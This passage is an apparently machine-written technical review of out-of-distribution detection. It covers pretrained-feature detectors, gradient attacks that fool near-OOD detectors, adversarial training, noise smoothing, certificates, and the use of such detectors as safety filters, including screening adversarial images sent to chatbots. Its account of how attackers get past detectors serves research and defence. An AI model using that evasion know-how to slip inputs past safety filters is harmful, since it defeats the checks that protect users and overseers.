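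Wang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to CIFAR-10's pixels and got an AUROC of only 0.02 for SVHN. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fitted a Gaussian to features from three sizes of DINOv3, a family of pretrained encoders, and got AUROCs between 0.983 and 0.997. Both detectors use a Gaussian density, so the improvement comes from the features.

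Encoders of this kind learn to give similar vectors to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image, which probably removes much of the variation in background and texture. That would lower σ in the earlier formula for near images, AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)).

### Near-OOD results on CIFAR

The table compares feature-based detectors with DUO, which also uses features, but from a diffusion model that has seen only ID images.

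| Detector | ID labels | Other training data | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | No | None | 0.876 | 0.657 |
| Mahalanobis, small DINOv3 | No | About 1.7 billion images | 0.864 | – |
| Mahalanobis, large DINOv3 | No | About 1.7 billion images | 0.970 | – |
| ReSCOPED, large DINOv3 | No | About 1.7 billion images | 0.969 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned vision transformer | Yes | ImageNet-21k | – | 0.980 |
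| SAL | Yes | Includes CIFAR-100 images | 0.956 | – |

(The first dataset in each pair is ID, and a dash means no result given here.)

If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.970 catches about 85% of OOD images at a 5% false positive rate, compared with about half for DUO. Barkley and colleagues also shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels before enlarging it for the encoder. This removes the resizing clue that may explain some of DiffPath's results.

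ReSCOPED, their second detector, trains a small diffusion model on the feature vectors. Its score comes from the gradient g of the log-density at z:

T(z) = ‖g(z)‖² / (−Tr ∇g(z))

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, g(z) = −z, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. T(z) is close to 1 for typical vectors, and the detector flags values of T that are rare among ID images. Similar typicality tests barely beat chance on CIFAR-100 when applied to pixels. With the large encoder, ReSCOPED and the Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results, which suggests that the choice of features matters more than the score.

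The comparison with DUO is unequal, however, because DINOv3's training images almost certainly include many of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-100, which the Gaussian was not fitted on. Still, outside data doesn't guarantee an advantage, since the small DINOv3 scored slightly below DUO.

SAL, in the last row of the table, uses outside data even more directly. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), it learned from unlabelled images, 10% of which came from the CIFAR-100 training set, and was then tested on detecting CIFAR-100 test images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show why such a result may not carry over to other OOD images. They fitted linear scores to classifier features using ID and OOD images, then compared how the scores performed on test images from a dataset used for fitting and on test images from a dataset not used for fitting.

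| ID dataset | No OOD data used | OOD dataset used for fitting | New OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted score did worse on new datasets than a score that used no OOD data. It had learned to recognise particular datasets instead of unfamiliar images. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation dataset did not cause this problem.

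### ImageNet and the knowledge inside the encoder

Larger images allow near-OOD detection at a finer level, such as between related species. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID, label-free Mahalanobis on the large DINOv3 scored 0.865 on SSB-hard and 0.908 on NINCO, the two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD. The small version scored only 0.714 and 0.700.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. They examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier re-annotation had not assigned to any ImageNet class, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Because these images went through the same collection process as the ID images, a detector can't rely on differences in how two datasets were made.

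They tested 21 scores on eight classifiers. The table gives the results for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier, using the best score for each OOD set.

| OOD set | OOD images missed at a 5% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

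Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer can't choose the best score for OOD images they haven't seen. EVA02-L also learned from the labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that supplied the images in ImageNet-OOD. ResNet-50, the only one of the eight trained solely on ImageNet's thousand classes, missed 80% of Fi-ImageNet-1k.

In a further experiment, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested whether the features lack the necessary information. They used models that match images with text, and compared each image with the names of the ID classes, with or without other names. SigLIP2-g, the best of these models, missed 72% of the OOD images when given only the ID names. Adding names of similar objects suggested by a language model reduced this to 51%, and adding the correct names of the OOD objects reduced it to 6%.

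The features therefore contain enough information to separate most of these images, but the detector has to know which unfamiliar objects to look for. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's theorem similarly led to the requirement that developers specify which OOD distributions matter. Giving the detector the correct names also gives it most of the answer, so the 6% reflects the potential of the features rather than the performance a deployed detector could achieve.

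A detector without labels faces a further problem, because the labels determine what counts as a new category. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes tests in which ID and OOD images share nearly all their features, such as the same face with different expressions. An encoder that groups photographs by person would put the two expressions close together, but an expression recogniser should treat one of them as unfamiliar. The paper argues that the CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 test has much less overlap, so it gives too little assurance for such applications.

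### Do near and far detection trade off?

Jaziri and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that near-OOD and far-OOD detection trade off. Some comparisons support this. In ImageNet results listed by *RankOOD* (2025), a detector using the maximum softmax probability flags 55% of ID images when it catches 95% of near-OOD images, and 35% when it catches 95% of far-OOD images. A nearest-neighbour score does worse on near images, at 60%, but better on far ones, at 27%. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't fit this pattern, because it does worse than the other two on both near and far images, at 79% and 62%.

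Several methods improve one without an obvious cost to the other:

- *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a combination of scores beats the individual methods on both near and far images.
- *MahaVar* (2026) adds the variance of an image's distances to the different classes, and reports the best results on both near-OOD sets and two of three far-OOD sets.
- *OODD* (2025) raises the far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 0.936, compared with 0.824 for the next best method, with similar near-OOD performance.

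Moving from the small to the large DINOv3 encoder raised the Mahalanobis AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 0.864 to 0.970 but lowered it for SVHN from 0.997 to 0.983. This small trade-off is in the expected direction.

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that some trade-off is unavoidable. If a refined score reverses the original score's order for even one pair of images, it lowers the AUROC for some pair of ID and OOD distributions. But the OOD distribution need not be far-OOD, and a real system might never encounter such a pair.

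Training choices also affect near and far detection in similar ways. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (January 2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested 21 detection scores on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different methods. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to the standard model's 76%, then declined slightly, and the pattern was similar for near and far images. The decline came with training methods that blend images or otherwise regularise the network heavily. These methods compress the network's features and make those of ID and OOD images overlap more.

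The combination of training method and score explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than either factor did alone. Krumpl and colleagues also found that the maximum softmax probability separated OOD images from correctly classified in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.677. For the nearest-neighbour score, the figures were 0.891 and 0.840. Softmax scores therefore partly detect the classifier's mistakes, and their apparent near-OOD performance depends on how many mistakes it makes. The trade-off between near- and far-OOD detection seems to depend on the particular score and encoder.

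### Strong near-OOD detectors under attack

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked the fine-tuned vision transformer from the first table. Its AUROC of 0.980 was higher than an estimate of 0.96 for humans. He altered CIFAR-10 images so that a detector fitted to CIFAR-100 would accept them, changing each pixel value by at most 1 level out of 255.

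| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | Below 0.10 |

(CLIP, a model that matches images with text, received the names of both the ID and the OOD classes.)

The attack follows the gradient of the detector's score. To first order, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that helps the attack changes the score by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so many tiny contributions can add up to a large change. Fort enlarged the images to 384 × 384 pixels before attacking them, which gave him 442,368 values to change instead of 3,072. He found that lower resolutions were more robust.

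The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all ID images, much as the likelihood ratio subtracts a background model. It lost the least, but the loss was still 0.25. Fort used only 128 altered images, but the losses are far too large to be sampling error.

He also ran the attack in reverse, altering an ordinary CIFAR-100 photograph of a crab so that the detector rejected it. Rejecting an altered ID image is a false alarm, whereas accepting an altered OOD image defeats the detector's purpose. PixelCNN earlier faced an attack different from both, in which an altered ID image had to fool the classifier and also pass the detector.

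This difference changes what "robust" means. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for treating adversarial images as OOD. By its standard, a robust detector should accept an altered ID image and pass it to the classifier, which must withstand the attack by itself. A detector that is robust in this sense can't replace a detector of adversarial examples, because the more robust it is, the more altered ID images it accepts.

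### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network with altered images. For each training image, an attack searches for the allowed change that does most damage, and the network learns from the result. A detector can apply this to both ID images and a collection of outliers, with an objective of the form

E_ID[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)] + λ · E_outlier[max over δ of confidence(x + δ)]

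where each entry of δ is at most ε in size and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The first term asks for correct labels under attack, and the second for low confidence on outliers under attack. This requires retraining the network and, for the second term, a supply of outliers. Its robustness to unfamiliar images may therefore depend on how well those outliers represent them.

Adversarial training alone makes classification and detection worse on ordinary images. Krumpl and colleagues tested detectors on a series of adversarially trained ResNet-50s. When training allowed no change to the images, classification accuracy was 75.9% and the detectors' average AUROC was 0.889. When training allowed a total change of 3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, these fell to 62.9% and 0.799. The study did not attack the detectors, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training helps against attacks.

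### Smoothing a score with random noise

Stoica and colleagues avoid retraining with ROSS, a method that smooths an existing score in which a high value means ID. It works as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise to each.
2. Compute the original score for every copy.
3. Take the median of the scores, M, and their median absolute deviation, V, which measures how much they vary.
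4. Raise the score of images that look ID and have stable scores.

The last step uses a threshold τ, below which only 5% of held-out ID images have their median:

S = min(τ, M) + max(0, M − τ) · (1 + 0.05/V)

The bonus assumes that scores vary less around ID images than around OOD images. It has no effect below τ, because some far-OOD images have low but very stable scores. A detector whose threshold is τ therefore makes the same decisions with or without the bonus, and only the median smoothing makes a difference.

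On CIFAR-10, when an attack changed OOD images by up to 8 levels, the AUROC of GEN, a score based on the entropy of the classifier's output, fell to 0.035. With ROSS, it was 0.543. When the attack altered ID images instead, ROSS raised the AUROC from 0.260 to 0.569, so it protects about equally against both attacks. PRO, an earlier method that lowers scores by making small changes to the image, had an AUROC of 0.541 when the attack altered ID images but only 0.196 when it altered OOD images, though it was combined with a different base score.

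Still, 0.543 and 0.569 are barely above chance. On CIFAR-100, ROSS with the same base score reached only 0.44 in either direction. ROSS keeps the attacker from reversing the ranking almost completely, but a detector with these scores would have little practical use.

The amount of noise determines the balance between ordinary and robust performance. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over all OOD datasets, with attacks of up to 8 levels.

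| Noise σ | No attack | ID images altered | OOD images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

Stoica and colleagues choose 0.1 and call the loss on ordinary images minimal, but AUROC on those images is more than six points lower than with 0.025. On unattacked CIFAR-100 images, their detector scores 0.841, slightly below DUO, even though it uses ID labels and DUO does not.

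The robustness figures may also be too high, because the main attacks targeted the original score rather than ROSS. An attack that targeted ROSS directly, averaging over the noise, did slightly less damage, but that test used only 5 noisy copies and one attack strength. PixelDefend and DiffPure also looked robust until other researchers designed better attacks.

### What a certificate covers

Smoothing can also provide a proof. Moving the centre of Gaussian noise by a distance r can raise the probability of any set of outcomes from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). It follows that for every image within r of x, the true median score lies between two quantiles of the scores of noisy copies of x:

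Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

No change of size r can make the detector reject the image if the lower quantile is above the detector's threshold, or accept it if the upper quantile is below the threshold.

Stoica and colleagues claim only empirical robustness, perhaps because a guarantee would cover only very small changes. With σ = 0.1 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives r = 1.74. The lower quantile is then about 10⁻⁶⁷, too small to estimate by sampling. With 25 copies, the lowest score is a valid lower bound at 95% confidence only for changes of up to about half a level at every value. More noise would extend the guarantee, but at σ = 0.25 the detector hardly works even without an attack.

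Interval bounds offer another kind of certificate. If a layer computes Wx + b and every input can change by up to ε, its j-th output can change by at most ε · Σᵢ |Wⱼᵢ|. Carrying these ranges through all the layers gives a proven limit on the final confidence. GOOD, a detector trained with such bounds, can guarantee low confidence around some OOD images. But *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) found that GOOD and two other detectors trained to resist small pixel changes were still vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating or rescaling the image. GOOD's guarantee covers only pixel changes of up to ε, so it may not hold for these. Tramèr's reduction also suggests that robust detectors will improve only about as fast as robust classifiers.

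Detectors built on learned features depend much less on low-level statistics than generative detectors do, at least when the encoder has learned to distinguish the relevant kinds of object. They remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, since an attacker can change the features with pixel changes too small to see. Robust training and smoothing limit the effect of these attacks but lower performance on ordinary images.

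## What does this mean for a detector used as a safety filter?

A safety filter is a detector that decides whether an input goes on to another system, stops there or goes to a person. A generative detector could do this in front of a medical classifier, a robot's controller or a chatbot that accepts images. It might have to catch any of the following:

- faulty or corrupted data, such as a recording made with the wrong settings
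- unfamiliar content, such as a disease or an object missing from the training data
- inputs from an attacker who wants them to get through

The evidence for generative detectors is fairly good for faulty data, mixed for unfamiliar content and poor for attacks.

### Faulty data

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained a classifier to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones, and a flow on the same recordings without labels. Each input covers two seconds from 19 electrodes at 100 measurements a second. Its 3,800 numbers make it similar in size to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072.

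They then simulated mistakes that can happen in a hospital, at three levels of severity. The table gives AUROCs for some of these mistakes. "Classifier confidence" is the maximum softmax probability. The goodness-of-fit test is the one from *The Signal in the Noise*, which checks whether the flow turns an input into proper noise.

| Fault | Classifier confidence | Log-likelihood | Goodness-of-fit test |
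|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate of 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.383 | 0.143 | 0.989 |
| Two electrodes swapped | 0.549 | 0.607 | 0.754 |
| All electrodes shuffled | 0.526 | 0.823 | 0.942 |
| Different reference scheme (bipolar) | 0.752 | 0.940 | 0.996 |
| Activity below 2 Hz filtered out | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.604 |
| Activity above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.511 | 0.016 | 0.990 |

Three other scores based on the classifier's output also stayed close to chance on most faults. The goodness-of-fit test did best on all 15 combinations of fault and severity. In a second hospital's data, density of states did slightly better on six of the 15.

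The generative model's raw likelihood failed on its own, as it does on images. Filtering out fast activity made the recordings smoother and raised their likelihoods, giving an AUROC of 0.016. The recordings with the highest likelihoods were completely flat.

Bomatter and Gouk also measured whether the filter improved the diagnoses. They set the goodness-of-fit threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% and rejected a recording as too uncertain if the classifier's calibrated chance of being right was below 60%. In the mixed set, half the recordings had the wrong sampling rate.

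| Filter | Ordinary recordings accepted | Accuracy on these | Mixed recordings accepted | Accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Goodness-of-fit test | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Classifier confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Without a filter, the classifier's accuracy on the faulty recordings works out to about 54.5%, when guessing would give 50%. The goodness-of-fit test accepted only about 0.5% of these recordings. Filtering by classifier confidence accepted about 90% of them, a slightly higher share than it accepted of ordinary recordings, but it was much better than the test at identifying ordinary recordings that were hard to classify.

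These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. Bomatter and Gouk helped to develop the best-performing test, the faults were simulated, and a real hospital would hopefully have far fewer than 50% faulty recordings. Mild faults, such as two swapped electrodes and the 2 Hz filter, were also much harder to detect.

The goodness-of-fit test again did better than likelihood on the corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs that Bomatter and colleagues used, where likelihood's average AUROC was only 0.59. The test detected artificial snow with an AUROC of 0.96 but fog with only 0.64. Both conditions matter to a driving system, though effects added to 32 × 32 photographs only crudely approximate real weather on a road.

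### Unfamiliar content

Most near-OOD results for generative detectors come from CIFAR, where even the best methods miss many images. The EEG experiments suggest that unfamiliar patients can be just as hard to detect. The goodness-of-fit test scored below 0.55 when Bomatter and Gouk fitted it to the first hospital's recordings and applied it to the second's, and 0.740 when they swapped the hospitals. They suggest that the second hospital's recordings may largely fall within the range of the first's, which would leave little to detect.

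Only 14 of the 950 people in the second hospital's training data were under 50, but younger people from the first hospital did not get noticeably higher OOD scores. A hospital that relied on this filter to flag patients of an unfamiliar age would probably miss most of them.

Unfamiliar data doesn't always cause errors. In a small experiment with nine people, Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier and detectors on one person's recordings. The goodness-of-fit test distinguished that person's recordings from those of the other eight. The classifier did considerably worse on six of the eight, but it did better on the other two than on the person it was trained on. Rejecting those two people's recordings would have been correct OOD detection, but it would not have improved safety.

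In medical images, the unfamiliar part can be very small. *KLIP* (2026) gives lesions, tumours and tears as examples, and notes that the most important shifts to catch are often among the hardest to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* points out that reconstruction error often fails on medical images too.

A score that adds up evidence over the whole image also dilutes a small anomaly. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a lesion raises ten of them by 2 each. The total rises by 20, but its standard deviation across healthy images is about 32, so at a 1% false positive rate the filter catches about 5% of lesions. If the filter instead checks 100 regions of ten patches separately, each with a false positive rate of 0.01%, the overall rate is still about 1%, but it catches over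 99% of lesions that fall within a single region. *KLIP* takes this local approach, using a diffusion model of ID images to locate the unusual parts of a scan while reconstructing it.

Robotics researchers mostly try to detect failure instead of unfamiliarity. An unfamiliar object in the background need not stop a robot that is still doing its task well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that recent robot controllers can often handle brief, mild OOD situations. Its method therefore adds up an OOD score over a sliding time window and combines the total with a measure of how uncertain the controller is about its next actions. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also scores a window of recent observations and actions, and sets its threshold using successful runs.

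### Attackers

The PixelCNN detector caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples but none from attackers who knew about it. Other detectors have failed similarly. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that a later group defeated 13 defences with attacks designed for each.

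Keeping the filter secret offers limited protection. Attackers can develop an input that fools a substitute model, and the same input may fool the real one. NIST reports that attackers who see only a classifier's outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Real attackers may use simpler methods than researchers do. NIST describes a commercial detector for phishing web pages that sent security analysts the inputs it was uncertain about. Among 4,600 of these, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, all or most of them apparently made with basic image edits instead of an optimised attack. The count excludes any adversarial examples that the detector confidently accepted, which matter most for a filter.

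Chatbots that accept images need protection too, since adversarial images can steer what they write. *DE-FIVE* (2026) proposes screening for malicious images using both Fourier features, which describe patterns of fine and coarse detail, and the vectors an image encoder produces. This combination could in principle cover both low-level statistics and content, but a convincing test would have to include an attack designed with knowledge of the detector.

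A more basic problem for a generative OOD detector in this setting is that it is unclear which images should count as in-distribution, since people send chatbots screenshots, holiday photographs, medical scans and drawings. Harmful images can also be statistically ordinary. For example, a photograph of a page of dangerous instructions looks much like a photograph of a recipe.

### What happens with a million inputs a day

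Suppose a filter receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are bad. If ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the detection rate at a false positive rate α is

detection rate = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

The table applies this to the AUROCs that Javid and colleagues report for DUO. The filter raises about 10,000 false alarms a day at a 1% false positive rate and about 100 at 0.01%.

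| ID vs OOD | AUROC | Bad inputs caught, 10,000 false alarms | Bad inputs caught, 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.986 | 78 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 24 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.657 | 4 | 0 |

At the looser threshold, a reviewer would check about 130 flagged inputs for every bad one found in the top row, 410 in the middle row and 2,500 in the bottom row. At one minute each, checking the roughly 10,000 inputs flagged each day would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. With an AUROC of 0.876, the reviewers would find 24 bad inputs and the detector would miss another 76.

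Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because with an AUROC of 0.876, catching 95 of the 100 bad inputs would mean flagging about half of all ordinary inputs. To catch 90 with only 100 false alarms, the filter would need an AUROC of about 0.9998. A test with 500 images of each kind can't reliably distinguish 0.9998 from 0.999.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much worse it is to miss a bad input than to raise a false alarm. In the middle row, an input exactly at the 1% threshold is about 12 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one, but bad inputs are so rare that it still has only about a 1 in 850 chance of being bad. Flagging it makes sense if missing a bad input is at least 850 times as harmful as a false alarm, which could easily be true for a cancer diagnosis but probably not for a photo-sorting app.

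The normal formula is only a rough guide. For the wrong sampling rate in the EEG study, an AUROC of 0.989 implies a detection rate of about 86% at the filter's actual false positive rate, but the measured rate was about 99.5%. Results from Stoica and colleagues for a smoothed classifier score show a similar mismatch. When the score caught 95% of SVHN images, it flagged 60% of CIFAR-10 images, although its AUROC of 0.763 would imply 74%. For CIFAR-100, the formula and the measurement agree at 62%. In other cases the formula could be too optimistic, so developers need to measure the detection rate at the threshold they will use.

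### How long each image takes

Javid and colleagues timed several diffusion-based detectors on one A100, a high-end graphics processor, running one image at a time. The last column uses their times to show how many of these processors a million images a day would require. GEPC tests whether a diffusion model responds consistently when an image is transformed.

| Method | Network evaluations | Seconds per image | Average AUROC over 12 pairs | Processors needed |
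|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 0.784 | 2 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 0.897 | 4 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 0.784 | 4 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 0.817 | 42 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 0.838 | 110 |
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 0.771 | 2,209 |

DUO needs nearly 20 times as many network evaluations as DiffPath but takes about the same time, because it can run most of them in parallel. Processing images in batches would probably reduce the number of processors that all the methods need.

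Batching doesn't help when a single input needs a quick decision. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 8 metres in the 0.28 seconds DUO takes, and over 260 metres in the time EigenScore takes. In robotics, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that slow, repeated denoising makes it hard to apply existing OOD detectors to diffusion-based controllers.

### When do extra layers help?

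A second detector helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. On ordinary EEG recordings, the goodness-of-fit test accepted 98.5% and classifier confidence accepted 88.1%. If their rejections were independent, both would accept 86.8% of the recordings, and both accepted 86.9%. The two scores therefore seem to measure almost unrelated things, which is why combining them worked so well on the mixed recordings.

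Javid and colleagues give a formula for combining two scores into one. For equally weighted scores that each separate ID from OOD inputs by Δ standard deviations, the combined separation is

Δ · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the scores on ID inputs. The table shows the effect for two scores with an AUROC of 0.876 each, assuming that both are normally distributed and have the same correlation on OOD inputs.

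| Correlation between scores | Combined AUROC | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.949 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.882 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.876 | 24% |

Two detectors that both depend on fine detail are likely to be near the bottom of this table. Adding a second detector can even make the filter worse. If its score is uncorrelated with the first and contains no information about the bad inputs, weighting the two scores equally cuts the detection rate from 24% to 12%.

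Developers can also keep the two thresholds separate. Suppose two independent detectors each catch 24% of bad inputs at a 1% false positive rate. Flagging inputs that cross either threshold catches 43% of the bad ones, with about 20,000 false alarms a day. Flagging only inputs that cross both catches 6%, with about 100 false alarms a day. A single detector limited to 100 false alarms a day catches only 2%, so requiring both is an improvement, but it still misses about 94% of bad inputs.

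Layers that fail independently on ordinary inputs may still fail together under attack, because an attacker looks for inputs that get past all of them. NIST notes that different models tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries, so an attack on one model is more likely to work on another. A second neural network may therefore add much less protection against an attacker than against a broken sensor.

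For most applications, it makes more sense to use each layer to check for a different problem. A goodness-of-fit test could detect faulty data, a detector with a strong pretrained encoder could detect unfamiliar objects, and a measure of classifier uncertainty could flag ambiguous cases. However, the false alarms from each layer would add up. In the EEG study, the combined filter rejected 13% of ordinary recordings, most of them because the classifier was uncertain.

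### What to test and report

The most useful test inputs are near-OOD examples from the system's own domain. A hospital could use scans from other scanners, of patients outside the usual age range, and of diseases missing from the training data. Results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN help little in predicting how a filter will handle these. Testers should also include ordinary faults at several severities, since a filter that detects 19 shuffled electrodes may miss two swapped ones.

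Developers should report the detection rate and false positive rate at the chosen threshold, separately for each kind of bad input, because an average would hide differences such as the one between snow and fog. The number of test cases limits how high a detection rate they can claim. If a filter catches all 300 bad inputs in a test, the testers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of similar inputs, but not that it catches 99.9%.

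The false positive rate is easier to control than the detection rate. Bomatter and colleagues prove that their method can keep the false positive rate at a chosen level using only ID data, and that an inaccurate flow leads to more missed OOD inputs but not more false positives. No method can guarantee a detection rate without assumptions about the bad inputs, so a supplier can promise roughly how often the filter will wrongly flag normal inputs, but not how often it will catch bad ones.

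Even controlling false alarms requires enough representative data. If developers use 500 ID images to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2%, or 3,000 to 20,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example. With 5,000 images, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. In the EEG study, the filter was meant to reject 1% of ordinary recordings but rejected 1.5%, perhaps because the threshold was set using recordings from different people than the test recordings.

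Systems that score a stream of inputs need a threshold set for the whole stream. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* counts a warning at any moment of a run and reports how early it comes as well as how often it is right. If each of 200 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of successful runs would have at least one. Successive frames are usually similar, so the real rate would be lower, but developers should measure it on complete runs.

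Stoica and colleagues warn that a detector alone does not make a system safe. Tests of the filter should assume that the attacker knows how it works, and should cover attempts to trigger false alarms as well as attempts to avoid detection. Someone who can make ordinary inputs look suspicious could overwhelm the reviewers or shut out legitimate users.

Finally, developers should say what happens to flagged inputs. Bomatter and Gouk's design either withholds a prediction or passes the case to a human expert, but passing it on helps only if the expert has time to review it. Reports should state how many cases reviewers receive, how long they take and how many bad inputs they recognise. Developers also need to decide what the system does when no reviewer is available, since a robot in mid-movement or a car on a motorway can't wait for one.

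### NIST guidance and the EU AI Act

According to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, detecting adversarial examples is about as difficult as building other defences against them. The taxonomy supports testing with attacks designed for the specific defence. It describes adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the most resilient approaches, though all three involve trade-offs between robustness and accuracy.

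*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft of a new edition, published for NIST in November 2026. It is meant to inform future standards and practice guides, so it doesn't itself impose requirements. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and is open for comments until 18 December. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. For a filter, that would mean repeating the tests as inputs and attacks change.

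The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements are general. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention OOD detectors or set a minimum detection rate.

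Two paragraphs of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act correspond to the different jobs of a filter. One requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. The other requires resilience to attackers, including, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025) also separates robustness to natural changes in the data from robustness to attacks. A good result on corrupted data would therefore not be enough to show that a filter is resilient to an attacker.

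Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs. This could apply to a filter that updates its threshold using inputs it has accepted, because each missed OOD input would make the next one look more normal.

These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products. The standards that will supply the technical details are also mostly unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management, and the others are still in development. Systems that meet these standards will count as compliant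 with the matching requirements. Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and hope to inform the standards.
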